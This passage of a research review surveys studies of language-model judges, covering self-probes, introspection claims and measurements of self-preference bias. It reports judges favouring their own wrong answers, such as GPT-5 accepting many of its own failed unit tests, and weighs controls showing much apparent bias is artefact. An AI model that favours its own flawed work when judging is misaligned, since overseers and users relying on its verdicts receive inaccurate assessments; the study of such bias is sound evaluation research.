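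Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that, because of this agreement, an outside probe could do well by detecting signs of the outside model's own success. To remove this shortcut, they tested the probes, without retraining them, only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

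A gap then appeared on the factual questions for all three models. Its reported size, about 5%, is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC that the self-probe closes:

(self − outside) / (1 − outside)

An outside AUC of 0.50 and a self-probe AUC of 0.53 would give 6%. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B as a possible outside source, the raw gains, averaged over layers, were mostly between 0.015 and 0.034. The published figures also imply that the self-probes reached AUCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, so they were poor judges despite their advantage.

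The test may also overstate the self-probe's advantage. If an outside probe has learned to detect signs of the outside model's success, those signs will mislead it on every question where only one of the two models succeeds. This could explain part of the gap. This effect would still imply that hidden states contain some model-specific information, but it would make the gap a doubtful measure of how much a judge would gain from using its own hidden states.

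In mathematics, probes trained on a model's own representations had no advantage over outside probes, even where the models disagreed, and on a set of school problems the outside probes usually did better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that factual success depends on what a particular model can retrieve from memory, whereas any competent model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem. The results by layer fit this account, since the advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth.

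Much of the signal is simpler than self-knowledge. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance on the three factual datasets. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies networks that run the same layers repeatedly, reports a related problem. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to a measure of question difficulty when comparing across different questions. They still helped separate two answers to the same question, which is the comparison that matters for best-of-n selection.

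### Judging with another model

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied the same question using whole models instead of probes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each would answer MMLU exam questions correctly. The judge was given only the question in one version, and both the question and the answer in the other. The figures are AUCs.

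| Model that answered | Judge | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better judge of both models. Its lead was largest when it was given Llama's answers, probably because it had learned more of the material and could identify wrong answers. Xiao and colleagues put more weight on accuracy, where the differences look smaller. Given only the question, Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy, and Llama predicted its own with 77.6%. But AUC is the better guide here, because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so a judge that always predicted success would be about as accurate.

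The same pattern held without fine-tuning. Mistral-7B judged its own answers with an AUC of 0.633, while Qwen3-8B judged them with an AUC of 0.844. Qwen3-8B was also the best judge of its own answers, though with a lower AUC of 0.794. A developer choosing between these judges would do better to pick the more capable model than one from the same family as the model being judged.

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the past successes and failures of eight models, including itself, to produce what they call a generalized correctness model. It predicted Qwen3-8B's own correctness with an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. On Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight models, it reached 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a judge trained specifically on Phi-3-mini. The general judge was trained on about eight times as many examples as each specialised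 one, so these results don't cleanly compare self-knowledge with outside knowledge. They do suggest that much of what a judge learns about one model's mistakes applies to others.

Knowing which model had answered helped the judge little. For a version of the judge that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name lowered the AUC from 0.852 to 0.847. When trained on MMLU and tested on trivia, the general judge ranked answers as well as a judge trained on trivia, but its probabilities were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the trivia judge. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data removed most of that difference.

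These findings are compatible with the small factual gap that Ashuach and colleagues found. MMLU contains many questions on which strong models agree, and fine-tuned judges may not use their hidden states in the way a probe does. Villuri and colleagues compared probes directly, on the logic task where the small Qwen3 model always answered "Yes". A probe on the hidden states of Phi-3.5, a larger model from Microsoft, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.990, compared with 0.964 for a probe on Qwen3's own states. When models wrote free-form answers, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat the hidden-state probes on new data, so a judge could have done as well there without any access to the generator.

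### Introspection and the outside observer

Researchers also usually test claims about introspection by comparing a model with an outside observer. *Looking Inward* (2024) proposed a test in which one model reports a fact about its own behaviour and a second model, trained on the first one's behaviour, tries to predict the same fact. If the first model does better, it may have used information that the second could not access. The paper reports that the first model did better on short tasks, but the models struggled to predict properties of longer outputs such as stories.

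A dispute about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its tokens, shows the need for an outside observer most clearly. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) had Google's Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and judged the temperature to be low. At a high setting, it wrote something much stranger and judged the temperature to be high. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection because the report was accurate and the temperature had caused it, through the sentence. They offered the examples to clarify a concept and did not measure accuracy.

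Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could read the sentence and make the same inference. They compare this to a person waking up, reading a thermometer someone else has used on them, and concluding they have a fever. Their stricter definition of introspection requires a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

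They then varied the style of the sentence separately from the temperature, using four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. A model also judged its own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence. But no model beat chance, so this second test had little power to detect an advantage in judging oneself. The first test is stronger evidence because it shows that the reports depended on the requested style.

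A model that rates its own answer highly because the answer sounds assured is relying on evidence that any reader has. A model can also report accurately what it is able to answer without inspecting its hidden states at the time. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a network may have separate circuits that model its own abilities, and these could be right about a topic in general but wrong about a particular answer.

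The wider evidence on introspection is divided. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, although success on one task does not transfer easily to others. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that deployed models lack this self-knowledge and argues that nothing in their training selects for it. Neither finding would settle whether a judge based on a model's internal signal tracks truth, since a model could perfectly predict its own behaviour, including the wrong answers it would give and endorse.

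### What self-access is worth to a judge

Whether a judge should rely on the generator's beliefs depends partly on how often they favour the right answer. Lu's supplementary counts allow a rough estimate, because each question contributes one right answer and one wrong one. Across the four models and two subjects there are 12,438 such pairs:

| Verdicts on the two answers | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
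| Right answer endorsed, wrong answer rejected | 28% |
| Both endorsed | 25% |
| Both rejected | 44% |
| Right answer rejected, wrong answer endorsed | 3% |

When the verdicts differed, they favoured the right answer about nine times out of ten. In this sample, the model's belief is therefore a useful signal for choosing between two answers to the same question, and reading it from hidden states takes little compute. The most common failure is that both answers get the same verdict. A graded score might separate some of those pairs, but we can't tell how many from the counts.

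Belief is a worse basis for deciding whether to accept an answer at all. The models endorsed 28% of the wrong answers in these pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 75% of the wrong answers on mathematics.

A stricter threshold may not help. In the made-up example, wrong answers that the model endorses score 6 and right answers that it rejects score −6, so any threshold high enough to exclude those wrong answers also excludes the right ones. Excluding only the wrong ones requires information that ranks them differently, such as a unit test or an outside judge that does not share the generator's error.

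## Measuring how far models favour their own outputs

To measure self-preference, researchers need to know whether the judge's own output and the output it is compared with are equally good. The methods differ mainly in how they determine this.

The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that GPT-4 preferred its own news summaries in 88% of comparisons and the alternatives in 3%. This result alone doesn't prove bias, because a fair judge would also have picked GPT-4's summaries most of the time if they were better.

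A win rate can suggest that a model favours its own outputs even when it underrates them. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers to open-ended instructions with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time. Llama, judging the same pairs, preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so each model seems to favour itself slightly. However, a panel of three outside models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers.

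### Subtracting an outside judgment

That example comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, who use the panel's verdicts as "gold" judgments and subtract them. They assume that a judge's score for an output is its true quality plus a bias. If q is the quality gap between the judge's output and its rival's, and b is the bias, then

DBG score = average of [sigmoid(q + b) − sigmoid(q)]

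DBG, the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is in practice the win rate of the judge's own outputs under the judge minus their win rate under the panel. For Qwen2.5-72B it is −2.2 percentage points. The sigmoid makes scores from different pairings hard to compare. A bias of b = 0.5 adds 12 points when the two outputs are equally good (q = 0) but less than 2 points when the judge's output is far better (q = 3), because that output would have won nearly every time without the bias.

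The panel consisted of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the stronger model's win rate was 66% according to the panel and 63% according to the people, but they agreed on only 74 of the pairs. The panel's averages are therefore more reliable than its single verdicts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models were less biased. The DBG score was 41.7 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. Differences in the models' ability to judge could explain much of this gap, because the score controls for the quality of the outputs but not of the judge. A judge too weak to tell good answers from bad will choose more or less at random, so its own answers will win about 50% of the time. If the panel gives those answers a win rate of 8%, the DBG score will be 42 points without any favouritism.

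Another difficulty is that some judges are generous to everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with this by fitting a regression:

judge's score = α + δ + βS + γ·own + λ·family + η + error

S is the score that human raters gave the output. The constant α is common to all judges, δ is the judge's general leniency, and β is how strongly its scores follow the human ones. η adjusts for the quality being rated, such as completeness or conciseness. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the output and 0 otherwise, so γ is the judge's self-preference, and λ is its preference for outputs from other models in its family. In a simplified example from the paper, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If human raters give two outputs 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to one written by another model and 0.65 to one it wrote itself.

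People rated 5,364 answers from nine models on six qualities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B judged its own answers more harshly than others, especially on faithfulness to the source. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but they could change the ranking of models whose scores are similarly close.

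The estimate of γ includes any difference between the judge's preferences and the human raters' that coincides with authorship. Suppose a judge scores bulleted lists higher than people do and also writes a lot of them. Its γ will be positive even if it rewards lists from every model equally. The estimate can also include real differences in quality that noisy human ratings miss, and the raters' agreement was only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reassuringly, the results were similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from models outside the family they were testing.

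### Favouring an answer that is wrong

Some of these problems disappear when the task has an answer key. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on competition mathematics, MMLU exam questions and short programming problems. They focused on comparisons where exactly one of the two answers was right, and calculated two figures:

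legitimate share = votes for itself when right / all votes for itself

harmful propensity = votes for itself when wrong / all comparisons in which it was wrong

On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97% and a harmful propensity of 86%. A model that is usually right can score high on both. If it is right in 96 of 100 comparisons and votes for itself every time, 96% of its votes are legitimate, but it has also backed all four of its wrong answers. A high legitimate share is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair, though it is good evidence that the model is capable.

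Across the models, Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger generators were better judges overall but tended to favour themselves more when they were wrong. This appears to conflict with the DBG results, where larger models looked less biased. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a decomposition that helps to reconcile them:

net bias = (1 − A)·W − A·(1 − R)

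A is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. R is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer in those comparisons, and W is the same probability when its answer is worse. The first term measures how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and the second measures how often it fails to vote for its own answer when that answer is better.

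A judge might give the better answer in 70% of comparisons (A = 0.70) and vote for itself in 90% of those (R = 0.90) and 40% of the rest (W = 0.40). Its unearned credit is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 and its unrecognised merit is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. The net bias is therefore 0.05, because the judge votes for itself 75% of the time when its answer is better only 70% of the time. If R falls to 0.80, the net bias becomes −0.02 and the judge appears to underrate itself slightly, although it still votes for its worse answers 40% of the time. A strong model has few worse answers, so even a large W adds little to its net bias. W matters more than net bias for best-of-n selection and training, where the harm comes from mistakes that score highly.

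### Counting failed criteria

A high W could still come from a judge that is easily fooled by everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compare the judge's mistakes about its own outputs with its mistakes about other models' outputs. They use rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria, and count how often the judge marks a failed criterion as met:

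ratio = (share of its own failures it accepts) / (average share of unrelated models' failures it accepts)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Rubrics might leave less room for bias than an overall score. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also studies structured evaluation as a remedy.

Pombal and colleagues used 12 models as both generators and judges on three sets of tasks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions a program can check, such as "no commas". On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each of 5,685 unit tests became a criterion. On both, self-preference appeared even though the criteria were objective. The evidence on IFEval was weak, however. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly so after allowing for sampling error. The effects on LiveCodeBench were much larger:

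| Judge | Accuracy | Own failed tests accepted | Unrelated models' failed tests accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and had by far the highest ratio. Both can be true because GPT-5's programs failed only 337 tests, a tiny part of everything it judged. It wrongly accepted 128 of those failures, which is 38% of them but only about 2% of the tests its programs faced.

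GPT-5's ratio of about 20 is so high partly because it accepted only 1.9% of other models' failures. If it had accepted 2.9%, its ratio would have been about 13. Claude Haiku accepted the same share of its own failures as GPT-5 did, but its ratio was 1.71 because it also accepted many failures by other models. Llama 4 Maverick's two rates are 20 points apart and gpt-oss-120B's are 17 points apart, yet Maverick's ratio is less than a quarter of gpt-oss-120B's. GPT-5 still stands out with a gap of 36 points, so its result is not just an effect of the division, but "20 times more likely" is a poor description of how much harm the bias does.

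### How much of GPT-5's ratio is self-preference?

GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot, since a program that fails one obscure test looks much more convincing than one that fails everything. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 within most groups, though it was zero among programs that were fairly easy to judge. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B fell from 5.97 to 1.13 in one of the harder groups. They also compared GPT-5 with one other strong generator at a time, using only tests that both had failed, and found ratios between 5 and 12. Each of these comparisons rests on about 200 to 250 tests, and two programs can still fail the same test because of bugs that aren't equally easy to spot.

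The results for related models also suggest that self-preference is not the only factor. The judge gpt-oss-120B accepted about 30% of GPT-5's failed tests, compared with 20% of its own. It might favour models from its own family, or GPT-5's bugs might be harder to detect.

If GPT-5 misreads a problem while writing a program, it may misread the problem the same way while judging, and then expect the program's wrong output. The ratio also counts such cases as self-preference, even if the judge has no tendency to favour itself.

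A committee gives some idea of how much each of these explanations contributes. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five judges, one from each model family. On IFEval, none of the individual changes was significant. On LiveCodeBench, the committee lowered the ratio significantly for four of the five models, and GPT-5's fell from 20.15 to 4.18. The committee's LiveCodeBench ratios for the other models were 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B, 0.48 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.41 for Gemma 3 27B. This order is close to the models' ranking by programming ability, and GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so much of its remaining 4.18 is probably due to its failures being hard for any judge to spot.

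Pombal and colleagues also tested two possible correlates of the bias in the nine open models. One was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, so familiar text has low perplexity. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on IFEval. The models' own outputs rarely fell in the other three quarters, so this test provides little evidence about less familiar text.

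Self-recognition was more clearly associated with self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for the judge's own outputs was 1.88 when it identified them as its own and 0.72 when it didn't. This doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, because a judge might identify programs as its own when they look correct to it, and accept them for the same reason.

### Judges that are harder on themselves

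The third set of tasks, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and criteria written by people. No program can check these criteria, so the reference was a majority vote of five models. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and the bonus it gave itself, adjusted for its general leniency, was about 4.6 points out of 100. A bonus of that size would matter between closely matched models, but here it would only have widened GPT-5's lead, because GPT-5 was already 8 points ahead of the next model under the reference.

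Several judges had ratios below 1, so they accepted fewer of their own failures than of other models' failures. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.71, Llama 4 Scout's was 0.80 and Claude Haiku's was 0.90. Maverick had been biased towards itself on LiveCodeBench, so a judge's self-preference can vary between tasks.

The ratio also depends on which generators a judge's outputs are compared with. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's outputs only with those of similarly good generators, Claude Haiku's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. GPT-5's fell to 1.38 and Maverick's stayed at 0.71. A ratio moderately above or below 1 can therefore move to the other side of 1 when the comparison group changes, while more extreme ratios seem more stable.

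The reference is a weakness because models from every family, including the judge's own, voted on it. When the judge's family was left out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26. The main results therefore probably understate both models' self-preference on HealthBench.

### Swapping in another model's mistake

Roytburg and colleagues make the strongest case that researchers have overstated self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong is likely to be bad at judging answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. In that case, it should be just as likely to pick another model's wrong answer.

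Their test begins with comparisons that the judge's own answer should lose, according to an answer key or an outside panel. They then replace the judge's answer with one from another model that should also lose to the same opponent, and have the judge vote again. The measure is

surplus = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for substitute)

averaged over the comparisons. They applied it to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. The table below gives a selection of the results. The substitute's share is the first figure minus the surplus.

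| Judge | Task | Own worse answer | Substitute | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Competition maths | 40.8% | 42.4% | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Competition maths | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
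| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-ended instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

About half of Gemma-2-9B's apparent self-preference remained on open-ended instructions, and none remained on mathematics. The smallest Qwen model had a DBG score of 41.7 points, but it was evidently guessing, because it gave almost exactly half the vote to its own worse answers and almost exactly half to the substitutes.

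On average, the surplus was 89.6% smaller than the original figure, but 51% of the results for individual judges and tasks remained statistically significant. The conference page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the 89.6% in other ways, including as the share of reported instances with no sign of true self-preference. That description is hard to reconcile with half the results remaining significant, whereas an average reduction fits the detailed results.

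The 89.6% average needs careful reading because cases with a negative surplus count as reductions of more than 100% and pull it up. Gemma-2-9B's result on open-ended instructions fell by only 47%. The starting figure also overstates bias, because a judge choosing at random would pick its own worse answers half the time. The objection therefore most weakens measures like the harmful propensity, which include no comparison with other models' wrong answers. Pombal and colleagues' ratio and the regression in *Play Favorites* already include such a comparison, though neither matches answers question by question.

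The control also changes which models look worst. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest original figures (25.8%) but the highest surplus (10.3 points). A developer choosing a judge by the original figures could have picked the model with the most self-preference.

A substitute that loses to the same opponent may still be better or worse than the answer it replaces. For GPT-4's summaries, the substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4 may have preferred them because they were better, in which case its surplus of −22.8 points would not be evidence of a bias against its own outputs. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their substitutes had similar overall win rates, with a correlation of 0.85, so this is probably not a general problem. For strong judges, a bigger problem is that they make few mistakes to study. Qwen2.5-72B's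 surplus of 20.0 points in mathematics is based on only 20 wrong answers.

The same control makes the benefits of reasoning less certain. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before voting. With substitutes as a baseline, reasoning lowered Llama-3.3-70B's surplus on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points but raised Qwen2.5-7B's surplus in mathematics from 9.4 to 18.9 points. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on IFEval either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63 at high reasoning effort, while its accuracy improved from 84% to 92%. Some of that rise may again come from a smaller denominator, since a more accurate judge usually accepts fewer of other models' failures.

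### What survives the controls

The best evidence that some self-preference is real comes from a stricter version of the swap, in which Roytburg and colleagues kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Only the reasoning and wording then differ, so a shared error cannot easily explain a surplus. Averaged over mathematics, MMLU and programming, the surplus was 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. The other eight models had none. The averages reported with this check don't quite match the main results, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact sizes. The pattern suggests a moderate preference in some of the larger models and little or none in most of the smaller ones.

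Even this preference may not carry over to other kinds of judging. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. They collected 85 drafts that broke an IFEval instruction and paired each with a small edit that a checking program confirmed as a valid fix. The model that wrote the draft decided, within its original conversation, whether to accept the edit, and a model from another family made the same decision in a fresh conversation.

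Models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The gap was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there is no sign that models defend their own drafts. But the fresh models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on the author model's family, and a strict comparison model could hide some defensiveness in the author model. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. They also used mid-tier models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and simple instructions that leave little room for taste. Pombal and colleagues' weak results on IFEval are consistent with this.

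Recent work still finds a preference where quality is more subjective. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a model gives its own medical answer with the ranks outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. The effect remained after adjustments for the order of presentation and for generous scoring, and seven of the eight judges still showed it without a rubric. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) put four judges' scores for simulated complaint handling on a common scale and found that each judge favoured its own model family most. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other three judges, in contrast to GPT-5's results on LiveCodeBench.

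Neither study replaces the judge's own answer with an equally bad one it did not write, so they cannot show whether the judge favours its own work or has unusual tastes that also shape what it writes. The medical judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own, which suggests that authorship may matter less than what related models have in common. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates that family effect by never letting a judge score its own outputs.

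*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten recent models score selections, which contain no prose that could reveal their author. In the raw scores, GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than those of other models and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 points higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. After adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the apparent self-preference disappeared, leaving a small effect in the opposite direction. Together with the medical results, this suggests that much of the remaining preference depends on something in the judge's own prose.

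## Why a judge favours its own text

Some self-preference remains after researchers allow for the quality of the outputs and for judges that are easily fooled. A judge may favour wording that it finds familiar, text that it recognises as its own, or answers that it agrees with. The way a prompt presents the text may also matter. Each explanation implies a different way to make the preference disappear:

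| Proposed cause | What raises the score | Change that should remove the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Wording the judge finds probable, whoever wrote it | Comparing texts that are equally probable |
| Recognition | Signs that the judge itself wrote the text | Disguising the author |
| Agreement | A conclusion the judge would have reached itself | Comparing answers with the same conclusion |
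| Framing | A label or a place in the conversation that marks the text as the judge's | Presenting the text in a new prompt without a label |

These causes can act together, so a change that only weakens the preference may have dealt with just one of them.

### Familiar wording

Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each token of a text probable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log pₜ)

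N is the number of tokens, and pₜ is the probability the model gives token t after reading everything before it. If a judge gives the three words of "starts at noon" probabilities of 0.5, 0.625 and 0.4, the phrase has a perplexity of 2. "Commences at midday" means the same, but if the judge gives its words probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1, its perplexity is 10.

A generator mostly picks tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its text usually has low perplexity when the same model judges it. If judges score probable text higher, they will favour their own outputs even without any information about who wrote them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* and tested it on 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the answers, then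 compared the judges' choices with the human ones. Four of six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For these four, the pattern was much the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own, as expected if low perplexity causes the preference.

Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation less well. For all six models, their own answers were on average more familiar than other models' answers. Yet one of the four that strongly favoured familiar text, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers compared with the human raters. GPT-4 had the largest bias of the eight judges in the study. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test their explanation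 on it.

Perplexity may also accompany the preference without causing it. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. GPT-4's training probably favoured such explanations, which would make it more likely both to write them and to rate them highly. Chen, Wang and colleagues also name the judge's later training and the style of the answers as influences on self-preference.

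Familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference, since Pombal and colleagues still found it on programming problems among the outputs with the lowest perplexity. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues, reports that self-preference disappeared for selections of 20 ready-made story elements without prose, but this is weaker evidence against familiarity. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, so Chae and colleagues argue that judges should have found their own selections the most familiar. However, none of the models had written the story elements, so a model's usual choices need not have had a low perplexity.

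### Recognising its own work

A judge might instead detect that it wrote a text and score it higher for that reason. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this by training models to recognise their own news summaries. They showed a model an article with two summaries, and asked either which one it had written or which one it preferred. The score is the average probability the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 is chance. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, after training on 500 other articles from the same source:

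| Training task | Recognises its own summary | Prefers its own summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Training GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries made it prefer them almost every time. The effect also carried over between news sources. After training on XSum news articles, GPT-3.5 scored 0.74 for recognising its own summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.75 for preferring them. Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether the training had simply improved the models' summaries, and found that judges slightly preferred the ones written before it.

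The correlation does not show that recognition causes preference. The two answers also moved together when GPT-3.5 was trained on tasks unrelated to authorship. After being trained to pick the longer summary, it usually chose the other summary over its own on both questions, presumably because its own was shorter. All these tasks ended with a choice between "1" and "2", so the training may have taught GPT-3.5 to apply one rule to any question about two summaries. Panickssery and colleagues point out that a model could also use length to recognise its own work, and so length could be part of the causal path. They describe their results as evidence for the causal hypothesis but not full confirmation.

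The link was also weaker in Llama 2. After training on 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles, its recognition score on that source rose from 0.51 to 0.59, but its preference score stayed at about 0.50.

As with Pombal and colleagues' results, the causation could also be reversed, with a judge claiming a text as its own because it rates the text highly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which models that had to identify their own answers picked the answer they judged best.

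*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could tell which of them had written a text. Each model wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, and every model then guessed the author of each text. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, when random guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves. The models' written reasoning often associated high-quality text with the GPT and Claude families.

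Identifying the author of a single text is harder than choosing between two. GPT-4 picked its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time without special training. A network may also represent authorship without reliably naming the author. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found a direction in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny having written a text. This is good evidence that the direction influences claims of authorship, but it doesn't show that the direction influences quality scores.

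GPT-3.5 may not have had a self-preference at all. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary comparisons, GPT-3.5 gave its own worse summaries 47% of the vote on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 69% for other models' worse summaries. As with GPT-4, the newer models' summaries may simply have been better.

### Disguising the author

If recognition matters, disguising the author should reduce self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles. Each model chose an option and gave a reason, and a judge then compared its own answer with another model's. They focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right. In these cases, judges tended to prefer the answers they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

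A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the two versions. Results for four of the judges were:

| Judge | Chose the right answer: before | After | Recognised its own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
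| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

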